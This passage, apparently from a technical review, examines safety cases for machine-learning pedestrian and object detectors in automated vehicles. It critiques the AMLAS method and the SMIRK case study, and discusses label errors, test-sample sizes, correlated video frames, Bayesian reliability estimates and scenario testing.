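Some of these numbers have a physical basis. At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in the four seconds before a collision, which fits the 80-metre limit. The 93% figure has no such basis. Borg and colleagues took it from an AMLAS example in which a component has to identify people "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". Hawkins and colleagues use the figure to illustrate a performance requirement and do not derive it from a hazard. Borg and colleagues say they validated it for SMIRK through a feasibility analysis and system tests. Such tests can show that a detector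 reaches 93%, but they cannot establish whether that is safe enough.

The journal version of AMLAS, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), describes a better method, using the example of a car that must obey stop signs. The method starts with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, set for instance by comparison with a careful human driver. It then takes into account how many signs the car passes, how many video frames show each sign and how many detections the decision software needs. The result is a requirement to detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The paper does not give the calculation, so readers cannot check the 95% either, but the method does connect the number to harm.

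The next step in that example is riskier. Paterson and colleagues restate the separate limits on misses, false detections and position errors as one limit, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common score for detectors combines all three kinds of error, so few false detections could offset many misses. The engineers therefore have to show that any model that reaches 0.90 also meets each original limit.

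AMLAS allows either expert review or simulation for the validity branch. The SMIRK team held a formal inspection. Reviewers examined the requirements separately, compared their findings at a meeting two weeks later, and afterwards checked that each issue had been dealt with. The inspection led the team to add the robustness requirements on size and appearance to the first draft.

### Data

The data pattern has two branches under its main claim. One argues that the data requirements, if met, make it possible to train a model that satisfies the safety requirements. The other argues that the data meet them, with a separate claim for each of four properties:

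- relevance, or how closely the data match the intended environment and sensors
- completeness, or how well they cover its variations
- accuracy, chiefly of the labels
- balance, or how the examples are distributed among classes and features.

AMLAS also requires three separate datasets. Developers train and tune the model on development data and check candidate models on internal test data, but they never see the verification data.

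Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements and generated all their images by script. Eight simulated people each took part in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, and five geometric shapes each crossed the road in 20 more. The simulator records the exact position of every figure, so the labels are accurate almost by construction. To keep the three datasets distinct, the team gave each its own figures:

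| Dataset | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This split makes the final test more demanding, because the detector has to detect a child and a construction worker who do not appear in its training data. It also weakens the claim of balance, because the development data contain no children. Children make up 12.5% of the pedestrians in all three datasets combined, which Borg and colleagues compare with Swedish accident statistics, where children and young people account for 12% of pedestrian deaths.

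Simulators are especially poor at supplying examples of things that are not pedestrians. A camera on a real road records signposts, bushes and animals without anyone planning it, but SMIRK's images contain only what a script puts there. Only about 2% of the development images lack a pedestrian, and most of those show an empty road. The team found that it had to include some images of cylinders before the detector could tell the shapes from people. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question how to specify such negative examples for simulated data.

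### Learning

The fourth pattern is an argument that the team developed the model properly. One branch relies on the internal test results. The other uses a development log as evidence that the type of model, its parameters and the development process were appropriate. The log matters because many training choices leave no trace in the finished network.

For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues trained the small version of YOLOv5, which has about 7.5 million parameters, and recorded two choices that directly affect safety. The first was how to pick the best model from a training run. YOLOv5 normally gives most weight to how tightly the predicted boxes fit, but they used only average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5 between predicted and true boxes, because a simpler measure is easier to explain in a safety case. The second was the score above which a detection counts as a pedestrian. They set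 it at 0.448, which gave 0.1% false positives per image on part of the development data.

On the new images in the internal test data, that setting gave a rate of 0.42% within 80 metres, four times the limit, mainly because the detector mistook cones and spheres for people. The detector needed the filter to meet the requirement.

The filter is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It was trained on the development images, so it should reconstruct similar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection. The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, but the background obscured the differences between objects. It worked best on the contents of the detected box, stretched to a standard shape. Even then it could not reliably separate cylinders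 from people at close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 metres away.

On the internal test data, the filter cut the false positive rate to 0.012% and seemed to hardly harm detection, adding 20 misses in more than 100,000 images.

### Where a point-level proof fits

Engineers fill in the verification pattern once for each ML safety requirement. In one branch they claim that the verification was independent of development, and in the other they use testing, formal verification or both to argue that the requirement is met.

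A safety case that relies on test results must also justify that the test data are adequate for checking the intent of the requirement, and that the test platform is close enough to the one in the vehicle. If it relies on formal verification, it must justify that the proved property expresses that intent, and that the mathematical model in the proof represents the real network and its environment.

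A point-level proof belongs in this formal branch. Hawkins and colleagues list local robustness as one possible item of verification evidence, specified by the samples verified and the size of the region around each, but they give it little weight by itself. They write that a user learns little about a network's robustness in rain from knowing that it is robust at a single image when pixel values change by less than 0.06. Even a perfect proof of that kind lacks the justification that connects it to the requirement.

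SMIRK's limit of 7% misses within 50 metres shows how large that gap is. The verification data include 92,592 images at this distance. Even proofs for every image of the woman in business clothes would not cover any image of the construction worker, because no small region around an image of her contains one of him.

Burton and colleagues similarly accept that the method of Huang and colleagues is sound within the region it analyses, but see no clear way to extrapolate from the checked images to the whole input domain.

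Engineers can narrow the gap by defining the region in terms of a physical quantity. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues describe fog with a single number for its density. A verifier can then prove, for each image in the verification data, that no fog below a certain density changes the classification. Their illustrative curve shows the detector's average precision falling below 0.90 at a density of 0.5. If the car will meet only thinner fog, the engineers can argue that the robustness requirement holds. This argument still depends on a realistic model of fog, a representative set of images, and a network that current verifiers can handle.

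The SMIRK team used no formal verification because, according to Borg and colleagues, formal methods are less mature than testing for models as complex as YOLOv5. So none of the 34 artefacts in their complete safety case is a point-level proof.

### What the SMIRK tests found

Engineers from the partner company Infotiv, who had not worked on the model, led the verification on 208,884 images. The table gives the results for the detector alone and for the detector followed by the filter.

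| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image windows with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, within the 50-centimetre limit. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the filter meets all the requirements.

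The detection rates in the first row are misleadingly low because Borg and colleagues divide the correct detections by all images within 80 metres, including about 5,900 without a pedestrian. Among images that show a pedestrian, the rate is 99.9% without the filter and 98.0% with it.

The misses are more worrying, because the filter that brought the false positives under the limit also raised the misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 new misses, 13 were of the woman, 203 of the child and 2,546 of the construction worker, who is the only adult man in the verification data. Each type of pedestrian appears in roughly 29,000 images within 50 metres, so the component missed the construction worker in about 9% of his images. This is above the 7% limit, although the average miss rate of 3.2% is below it.

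The construction worker's clothes probably differ too much from the casual and business clothes in the filter's training images. The internal test could not reveal this, because both human figures in it wore clothes similar to those in training. Borg and colleagues check children separately, as the most troublesome group, and show that children pass, but they publish no such check for the construction worker. By this calculation, SMIRK does not meet its own requirement to identify pedestrians regardless of appearance.

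The effect on the road could be worse than one would expect from the 9% figure, because once the filter has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, whatever later images show. A wrong rejection in a single frame can therefore switch off emergency braking for a person.

### False positives that justify braking

In these tests, a predicted box counts as correct only if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. A false positive can therefore occur even when the detector finds a real pedestrian, if it draws the box too large or too small.

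In one of Borg and colleagues' examples, the predicted box was much smaller than the true one, so the overlap was 0.3. The true box was doubtful because a single visible pixel below the person's arm had probably stretched it. In another example, the predicted box was too large and the overlap was 0.4. In both cases a person was there, and braking would have been right if that person had been on a collision course.

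The detector alone produced 330 false positives within 80 metres, about half of them pyramids and half children. The filter rejected every pyramid. Most of the 23 remaining false positives were distant children, who occupy so few pixels that an error of one or two pixels leaves too little overlap between the predicted and true boxes. None of these meets the hazard workshop's definition of ghost braking.

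The same statistic can also make ghost braking look rarer than it is. Only about 4% of the images within 80 metres lack a pedestrian, and a shape can fool the detector only in those. The detector raised about 165 false alarms in about 5,900 such images, a rate of nearly 3%, compared with 0.21% for all images. On a real country road, most objects in front of a car are presumably not pedestrians, so the higher rate would be the relevant one for a detector without a filter.

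### Two versions of one limit

SMIRK's requirement on sequences has a different limit in the text than in the results table. A five-image sequence fails if the component misses a pedestrian more than once. The text allows at most 1% of sequences to fail, while the table allows 3%. With the filter, 3,499 of 152,090 sequences (2.3%) failed, so SMIRK meets the limit in the table but not the one in the text.

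This looks like a slip, and the paper does not show which figure the team intended. The difference matters because the component produces too many false positives without the filter and fails on too many sequences with it, so neither version meets every requirement as written. An assessor would have to ask for a correction. If 99% is right, the team would need a better filter or a new argument for accepting more misses.

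The slip also went unnoticed in the formal inspection, the independent verification and the paper's peer review, which Borg and colleagues count as a review of the safety case. An assessor would struggle to find out who approved which figure, because the project removed most of the record of who had contributed what after the industrial partners raised concerns about liability. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their work.

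### Deployment

The last pattern covers the component once it is integrated into the complete system. In one branch, engineers argue that the component still meets its requirements, using tests in realistic operating scenarios as evidence. In the other, they argue that it will continue to meet them in use. This requires the system to detect erroneous inputs and outputs and respond to them acceptably, and engineers keep a log of the errors they expect.

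The filter is SMIRK's main safeguard against such errors. When it rejects a detection, SMIRK does not brake and leaves control to the driver. That might be acceptable in this car, but the driverless shuttle on the hospital campus has nobody to take over.

The error log records two main weaknesses of the detector. The detector often misses children more than 80 metres away, which is outside the required range, and it has trouble with pedestrians who are partly outside the image. With the filter, the component missed 226 of the 1,031 pedestrians at the edge of an image, or 22%. These people are just entering or leaving the camera's view, so a miss may delay the detection of someone about to cross.

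For the integration tests, the team varied six properties, including the pedestrian's appearance, distance and direction and the speed of the car. This gives 2,430 possible scenarios with a pedestrian. The team ran 25 of them. Borg and colleagues say these cover every pair of values, but that would take at least 30 scenarios, because there are six appearances to pair with five directions.

SMIRK began to brake in all 25 scenarios, each time at the first frame after the radar alarm. Two of them still ended in a collision:

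| Scenario | Speed before braking | Speed at collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian starts 20 m away and runs straight towards the car | 16.00 m/s (58 km/h) | 15.99 m/s (58 km/h) |
| Pedestrian starts 15 m away and walks diagonally towards the car | 11.00 m/s (40 km/h) | 3.11 m/s (11 km/h) |

Both count as passed tests, because the pass condition is that SMIRK starts to brake. The system requirement is also only that it starts to brake, not that the car avoids the collision. This is partly fair for a perception component, since no detector can prevent a collision once a person is closer than the car's stopping distance. But somebody has to argue, for the whole car, that such collisions are rare enough to accept.

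The first collision also needs an explanation. The car and the runner close a gap of 20 metres in about one second. Even moderate braking should slow the car by about 5 m/s in that time, yet it slowed by only 0.01 m/s. The team measured the delay from the radar's first alarm to the start of braking, so a late alarm would not appear in the results. This was the only one of the 25 scenarios in which the pedestrian came straight towards the car.

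None of the 13 scenarios with geometric shapes caused ghost braking, even when repeated with small random changes. Borg and colleagues caution that every pedestrian had the same simulated radar signature and every shape had the same simple spherical one, so more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The team insists that nobody should ever install SMIRK in a real vehicle, so the argument about continued safety in operation relies on the design alone.

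### Other ways to structure the argument

AMLAS specifies what a team has to produce and where each item belongs, which makes omissions easy to spot. The method has spread beyond cars. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists SMIRK alongside published cases for a satellite that detects wildfires and a system that advises on sepsis treatment. It also offers a prototype tool that assembles the safety case automatically as users add artefacts.

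The weakness is that a team can supply every artefact without giving a good reason why each one is enough. In the SMIRK case, the completed argument for each stage is mostly a list of artefacts beside an adapted diagram. The argument includes the borrowed 93% and a rationale for it, but the rationale does not connect that figure to a tolerable risk.

An earlier pattern by Burton and colleagues, two of whom went on to develop AMLAS, puts more pressure on the reasons. It has a single central claim about the model's performance, surrounded by the six points that need arguments of their own. For the evidence itself, they write the required link as an implication. If a measurement E on a sample S exceeds a target, then the model keeps its guarantees G with sufficient probability whenever the assumptions A hold:

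E(S) > measurement target ⇒ P(G | A) > required performance.

The team has to justify the inference from the evidence to the safety claim. Burton and colleagues break that task into four questions: whether the evidence can reveal the faults that matter, whether the measurement relates to performance in use, whether the sample is representative, and whether the results can be extrapolated to the whole input domain. For SMIRK, the sample is three simulated people. Checking whether they are representative would have drawn attention to the construction worker, whose results differ greatly from those of the other two.

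Burton and colleagues also examined a network's internal features for evidence against their own claim. They trained a small pedestrian detector on street photographs and identified ten internal feature maps that responded to the lower half of the body. These maps were active for 80 to 85% of pedestrians with visible legs. When the researchers covered the lower half of each person, the figure dropped to between 5 and 25%. A detector that depended on such features could miss someone behind a parked pram, and an ordinary test set might contain too few such people to reveal the problem. The result is a reason to collect test images of people whose legs are hidden, but it does not prove that this detector misses them, because a feature map for legs should be inactive when no legs are visible.

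The CAE templates of Bloomfield and colleagues govern the individual steps of the argument rather than what the safety case must contain. In CAE, using 93% from an AMLAS example as the limit for SMIRK would be a substitution, which requires a side claim explaining why the two situations are equivalent. That requirement would expose the missing justification, unless the author left out the side claim.

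*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reviews the debate on driverless trains and recommends splitting the operational design domain into many narrow sets of operating conditions, or "micro" domains, each with its own requirement, training data and tests. This restores some of the traceability that a learned component lacks, since a reviewer can follow each narrow condition from requirement to result. A micro domain for construction workers within 50 metres would have turned SMIRK's hidden 9% into an explicit failure. However, the approach requires many small arguments, and someone must still identify conditions such as the presence of construction workers in advance.

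Thomas and Conrad also describe the strategy of safe.trAIn, a project on driverless regional trains. Its argument has five pillars:

1. development processes adapted to perception
2. unconventional forms of redundancy in the architecture
3. sufficient understanding of what causes the system's behaviour
4. tests with real and simulated data
5. safety monitoring during operation.

Only part of the safety case concerns the trained model. Thomas and Conrad expect measures applied to a single learned component to achieve low safety integrity at best, which is not enough for most safety-critical uses, so the architecture has to compensate for the remaining errors. They therefore advise engineers to write the safety case during development and use its weakest arguments to guide design choices, such as which of two architectures or testing methods to use. They also want the case to state how uncertain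 each argument is, because few arguments are simply true or false.

Their paper is a review, not a finished safety case, and the safety target at the top of the argument is still in dispute. The safe.trAIn project considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. Others would compare the system with a human driver, but one analysis of accidents suggests that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, so a target based on that figure would be much easier to meet than the 1% target.

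York's AMLAS covers only the learned component. In 2025 the university's researchers published a broader approach, the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* describes it as covering the whole system and treating safety as a sociotechnical matter as well as a technical one. A component case needs that wider setting because some safety questions are about people. In SMIRK, for example, the detector's test results cannot show whether an attentive driver will be there when the filter rejects a pedestrian.

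## Evidence from data and from testing

Most of the evidence about a trained perception network comes from labelled images and tests that use them. A test result is only as good as the images and labels used, so engineers have to justify the data before they can rely on the result.

### Four properties of a dataset

AMLAS asks for data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Each property needs its own check.

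To check that data are relevant, engineers compare the recording conditions with the conditions of use. Images for the campus shuttle should come from a camera at the same height and angle as the shuttle's own. If some come from the roof of a car, someone has to explain why the difference does not matter. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) warn in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that a new camera, different image processing or synthetic images can also cause a mismatch. A test on mismatched images does not give an accurate estimate of performance in service.

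To check a dataset for completeness, engineers list the ways in which inputs can vary, divide each into ranges and count the images in every combination. For a classifier of 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion (how much of the sign is hidden) give 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. They might find that no image shows a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Few datasets have images for every combination, so engineers have to collect more or argue that the gaps are harmless.

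The University of Warwick says its researchers and the driving-software company Wayve have created the first framework for testing driving datasets that does not depend on a particular system. The framework starts from the operational design domain. But no such check can reveal a kind of variation that nobody listed. For example, Abrecht and colleagues note that many datasets contain no electric scooters, so a detector would generally classify scooter riders as pedestrians.

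Balance concerns the proportions of different cases in the data. DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure was trained on records in which 93.6% of the patients were male, so its overall accuracy is weak evidence of its accuracy for women. The right proportions depend on what the data is for. Training data may need a higher proportion of wheelchair users than the shuttle will meet in operation, so that the network learns to recognise them. Data used to estimate the failure rate must match the proportions in the operational profile or be weighted to match them.

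Accuracy mainly concerns the labels. Several people can label each image, experts can check a random sample, or engineers can compare the labels with data from a second sensor. How labellers settle disagreements also matters. A model for retinal disease made 30% fewer errors when three specialists agreed on each label after discussion than when they voted.

### What label errors do to a measured failure rate

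Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used set of street scenes filmed from a car, were missing or inaccurate. They relabelled the pedestrians by splitting the work into very small questions, such as "Is it a real human?", and putting each to at least 11 people. A finished label took about 48 answers and nearly four minutes of working time. Software for detecting label errors missed up to 66% of these errors.

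The same group then relabelled all object classes in four datasets in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026). This raised the number of labelled objects in KITTI from 39,597 to 63,348. Many of the new objects are small or lie in areas that KITTI's makers deliberately left unlabelled. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed, 2.4% were missing from the original labels and 5.5% had badly placed boxes. Even these much lower rates are far above the failure rates that safety requirements allow.

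The new labels changed the detectors' scores. The table gives average precision on KITTI, a score out of 100 that combines missed objects, false detections and box placement:

| Detector | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 |

Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking of detectors as largely stable across the four datasets, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO rose from fourth of six to first. The three detectors that had ranked above it were trained on labels of the original kind and had probably learned to omit objects that the annotators had omitted. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions, was not trained on such labels.

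A missing label can hide a failure. Suppose the shuttle's test images contain 1,000 people, of whom 100 have no label because they are small or partly hidden. The detector misses 5% of the labelled people (45 of 900) and 40% of the unlabelled ones (40 of 100). The measured miss rate is 5%, but the true rate is 8.5% (85 of 1,000). The 60 unlabelled people whom the detector finds also count as false detections.

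Other label errors create failures that did not happen. If one in 500 person labels marks a person who isn't there, a perfect detector appears to miss 0.2% of people, which is 20 times a limit of one in 10,000. Engineers can examine every apparent failure by hand, but this only corrects label errors where the network disagrees with the label. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) has a similar limitation, because people checked only the labels that an algorithm had marked as suspicious. If a network learned from the same annotators' mistakes, its errors can match the labels, and both checks can miss them.

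### Keeping verification data from the developers

Even with perfect labels, a test can mislead if developers can tune the network to it. Suppose they train 20 versions of the shuttle's detector, each with a true miss rate of 5%, and test them all on the same 1,000 people. The measured miss rates will differ by chance. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will have a measured miss rate of about 3.7% on average. The developers would choose that version and report 3.7%, although it is no better than the rest. Related versions tend to make the same errors, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

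Abrecht and colleagues call this problem leakage. It can occur even when nobody sees the test images, because developers learn from the score each time they submit a new version. It also occurs when neighbouring video frames, or recordings from the same streets, are split between the training and test data. In Cityscapes, another dataset of street scenes, each city appears in only one part of the data, which avoids this overlap.

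Verification also has a different aim from development. The verification team looks for realistic images on which the network fails. If developers receive those images, they can train the network to pass on every one while it still fails on similar images. After a repair, the team therefore needs new images to check whether the whole class of failures has gone.

### Matching sources of failure to evidence

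Abrecht and colleagues list 14 "safety concerns", their term for the underlying sources of a network's functional insufficiencies. A concern leads to harm only through a chain of events. For example, a network that never saw a certain kind of stop sign in training may misread one on the road, and the car may then fail to stop. If the network mistakes the sign for another that also requires stopping, no hazard follows.

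They describe the problems and mostly leave the remedies to others. The right-hand column below lists evidence relevant to each concern, some of it from their examples.

| Group | Concern | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | Nobody can specify the operating conditions in full | Recordings from many real situations |
| | The data cover those conditions incompletely | Image counts for each combination of conditions |
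| | The world changes over time | Monitoring in service and tests on recent data |
| Data | Information leaks from tests into development | Separate recordings and restricted access |
| | Labels are poor | Relabelling of a random sample |
| | The data contain biases | Separate results for each group and condition |
| | Development data differ from data in service | Tests with the final camera and processing |
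| Network | Training choices have side effects | Recorded reasons and tests for those effects |
| | Confidence scores are unreliable | Comparison of scores with actual error rates |
| | Small input changes alter the output | Point-level proofs, noise tests, stability across frames |
| | People cannot follow how the network works | Analysis of internal features |
| Evaluation | Intended, specified and actual behaviour differ | Joint reviews and tests of the whole system |
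| | Metrics ignore danger | Metrics that weight errors by risk |
| | Behaviour in rare cases is unknown | Dedicated tests and an estimate of the remaining risk |

Point-level proofs appear in one of the 14 rows, alongside two other kinds of evidence. Proving the network safe around every test image would still provide no evidence about labels, leakage or rare cases.

### How many tests a claim needs

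Suppose a component fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Engineers who want at most a 5% chance that such a component passes every test need

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, this is close to 3/p.

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests needed |
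|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 99,857 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

The third row is the limit derived earlier for the shuttle's perception, per encounter with a person in the shuttle's path. At two such encounters an hour, reaching 99,857 would take nearly six years of driving day and night. If each test is an hour of operation, the last row requires about three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single vehicle.

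The 95% in this rule describes the test procedure. A component with a failure probability of p or more would fail at least once in at least 95% of such test campaigns. It does not mean that this particular component has a 95% chance of having a failure probability below p.

The rule also assumes that no test fails. With one failure, the number of tests required in the second row rises from 29,956 to about 47,400. If the engineers retrain the network to correct that failure, they have a new network and strictly have to start counting again. Tests must also follow the operational profile, because 30,000 successes on clear days are no evidence that the network works in low sun.

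### Why video frames are not independent tests

A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 29,956 frames in under 17 minutes. That much driving is not enough to prove a failure rate of one in 10,000, because consecutive frames are almost identical and should not each be counted as a new test.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of repetition. If N observations come in groups of m, and two observations in the same group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

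N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations. Take 50 clips of 20 seconds, or 30,000 frames in groups of 600. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 100 independent tests. If all of them succeed, the engineers can rule out a failure rate above 3%, not one above 0.01%.

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) show how much this changes the conclusions from real data. They studied a lidar detector that rejects its own uncertain detections. The share of wrong detections among those it accepts, averaged over frames, had to stay within a limit. They used one part of the data to choose the uncertainty level above which the detector rejects a detection, then tested on another part whether it stayed within the limit.

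For a limit of 1%, their version of the zero-failure rule requires at least 299 independent units to choose the level and 368 to test it. The nuScenes driving dataset has thousands of frames for this purpose, but they come from 150 recorded scenes. Setting aside a few scenes for preparation left 68 for choosing the level and 67 for testing it. KITTI provided 20 and 21 drives, respectively.

Of the 240 comparisons, 168 gave a definite answer when the sample size was the number of frames, but only five did when it was the number of recorded sequences. All five concerned a loose limit of 10% that Patel and Jung had included for exploration. By the same rule, 67 flawless scenes could support a limit no lower than about 5.4%, and 21 flawless drives could support one no lower than about 16%. Two of the best-known driving datasets are therefore too small to show that this detector meets a limit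 of 1%, however well it performs.

A second detector can reduce the amount of testing, because engineers can test each detector separately to an easier limit, but the saving depends on how strongly their failures are correlated. If two detectors each fail on one frame in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one frame in 100 million. For two detectors with the same failure rate p and a correlation of ρ between their failures, the joint failure rate is p² + ρp(1 − p). With a correlation of only 0.01, both fail on about one frame in a million, which is about 100 times as often as with independent failures.

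*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concludes that redundant detectors can reduce the required test data almost as much as fully independent detectors would, but only if the correlation between their errors is about as small as the failure rate. Even in its best case, with nearly unrelated errors, testing requires 36.9 billion independent frames for two detectors and about 5 billion for three.

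### Adding confidence from development

The zero-failure rule does not use what the engineers knew before the test. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose using conservative Bayesian inference to include this knowledge. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with test results. Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior for a neural network. The conservative method requires much less, such as a single statement that the engineers are 75% confident of meeting a certain failure rate. Its result is the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with that statement would give after the update.

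*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives figures for a safety system that acts on demand. The requirement is at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Before testing, an assessor is already 75% confident that the system fails at most once in 100,000.

The worst prior is easy to find. The 75% should go to the least favourable value it allows, a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000. The remaining 25% should go just above one in 10,000, where the system breaks the requirement but is still quite likely to pass many tests. After n failure-free tests, the confidence that the system meets the requirement is then

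0.75 × 0.99999^n / (0.75 × 0.99999^n + 0.25 × 0.9999^n).

With no tests this is 75%. It reaches 88% after 10,000 tests and 95% after about 20,500, roughly 9,500 fewer than the zero-failure rule requires. The saving depends heavily on the starting confidence:

| Confidence before testing | Failure-free tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

With a starting confidence of 50%, the method needs more tests than the simple rule. The two test counts are consistent because only the method gives a probability that the system meets its requirement.

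Zhao and colleagues propose basing the starting confidence on the whole development process. They divide a network's error into three parts: error that no classifier could avoid because the correct answers are uncertain, error due to the chosen type of network, and error due to imperfect training. Engineers cannot reduce the first part, only estimate it when they define the task and collect the data. A suitable design and careful training reduce the other two, and formal verification of robustness adds evidence about the finished network.

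This lets point-level proofs contribute legitimately to an argument about failure rates, but converting them into a percentage confidence is hard to justify. Raising the starting confidence from 50% to 75% replaces about 12,200 tests. A few thousand proofs about tiny regions, which cover almost none of the operational profile, cannot justify that increase by themselves. Zhao and colleagues also say that local robustness results do not justify claims about system safety on their own.

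The calculation again assumes that tests are independent. Zhao and colleagues reported a belief that dependence has a negligible effect when failures are rare, and called for further study. Salako and Zhao later found that the effect can be severe. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another, and lets the assessor state how likely successive results are to depend on each other.

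Suppose the assessor in the example thinks there is a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated. If they are, the worst case is a system that fails the requirement but whose results are all alike, so one success guarantees the next. With this possibility included, the same calculation never gives 95% confidence. Confidence peaks at about 90% after some 35,000 failure-free tests, then falls to 85% after 100,000 and 43% after 300,000.

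A system that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail about three times in 300,000. If it never fails, the assessor has more reason to suspect that the test cases are too easy or that the checking software overlooks failures, which is why confidence falls. A few isolated failures can give more confidence than none because they show that the test can detect failures.

If software is simple enough to be free of faults, the absence of faults can explain an unbroken run of successes, so confidence does not collapse in this way. Salako and Zhao do not expect automated vehicles to be free of faults, because their software depends on imperfect learned components. It is therefore worth using part of the testing effort for a perception network to check the test itself, for instance by including images on which the network is known to fail.

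### Testing by condition

An average over all test images can hide a bad result in one condition, as it did for the construction worker in the SMIRK tests. Engineers therefore also report results for subsets of the data, such as rain, darkness or wheelchair users. This requires much more testing. To rule out a failure rate above 1% in each of the 16,856 combinations for road signs, they would need 299 failure-free tests per combination, or about five million in total.

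A result from one condition may not hold in another. Patel and Jung tested this with their lidar detector by setting the rejection level on one condition and leaving it unchanged for another. On nuScenes, the estimated share of wrong detections among accepted ones rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. A standard measure of how well the uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, so engineers who looked only at that measure would have missed the increase in errors.

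These figures come from the frame-by-frame analysis, so they are weaker evidence than the number of frames suggests. The rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the cause.

Wherever an unchanged rejection level met the 1% limit in the new condition, the detector kept at most 29% of its correct detections. Each correct detection it rejects is a real car that it does not report to the planning software. A report on false detections therefore needs to include the share of correct detections kept.

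### Testing by scenario

Each image in a subset shows a single moment, whereas a scenario describes how a situation develops, such as a child running out from behind a parked van as the shuttle approaches at 15 km/h. The ISO standard *Scenario evaluation and test case generation* (2025) describes how to turn scenarios into test cases with defined inputs, steps and expected results. Its criteria for evaluating scenarios include how frequent, critical and complex they are.

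The number of possible scenarios grows quickly with the number of properties. Six properties with five values each give 15,625 possible scenarios. The SMIRK team used pairwise selection, which needs fewer tests because it requires only that every pair of values from two different properties occur together in at least one test. In the example above, 25 well-chosen tests are enough.

Those 25 tests leave most combinations of three values untested. Any three of the properties have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, and 25 tests can include at most 25 of them. At least 80% never occur. A smaller example shows why this matters. Suppose the light is low sun or overcast, clothing is dark or pale, and a person is standing or crouching. Four tests cover every pair:

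| Light | Clothing | Posture |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Dark | Standing |
| Low sun | Pale | Crouching |
| Overcast | Dark | Crouching |
| Overcast | Pale | Standing |

If the detector fails only when a person in dark clothes crouches in low sun, it passes all four tests. Such a failure is plausible for a camera, since each condition removes some of the contrast or shape that the detector relies on.

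Running each scenario only once is also a weakness because, by the zero-failure rule, a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%. Pairwise tests can find faults that one or two conditions trigger, but they do not follow the operational profile, so the share of tests passed cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

Search-based testing uses software to look for inputs on which the network fails. Burton and colleagues express its goal as the negation of the safety claim, which means finding an input that satisfies the assumptions about the environment but for which the network breaks its guarantee. One such input disproves a claim that the network is always right. Because the search targets difficult inputs, finding one does not show that the network fails more often than a claimed rate, such as once in 10,000 cases.

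### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage measures how much of the network the tests use, whereas scenario coverage measures how much of the environment they include. Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017) as a counterpart to code coverage, which fails for networks because one image runs practically all the code. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test raises its output above a chosen threshold. The reasoning is that a neuron that stays inactive in every test may produce an unexpected result when a new input activates it, which is a reasonable argument for looking at images that activate such neurons.

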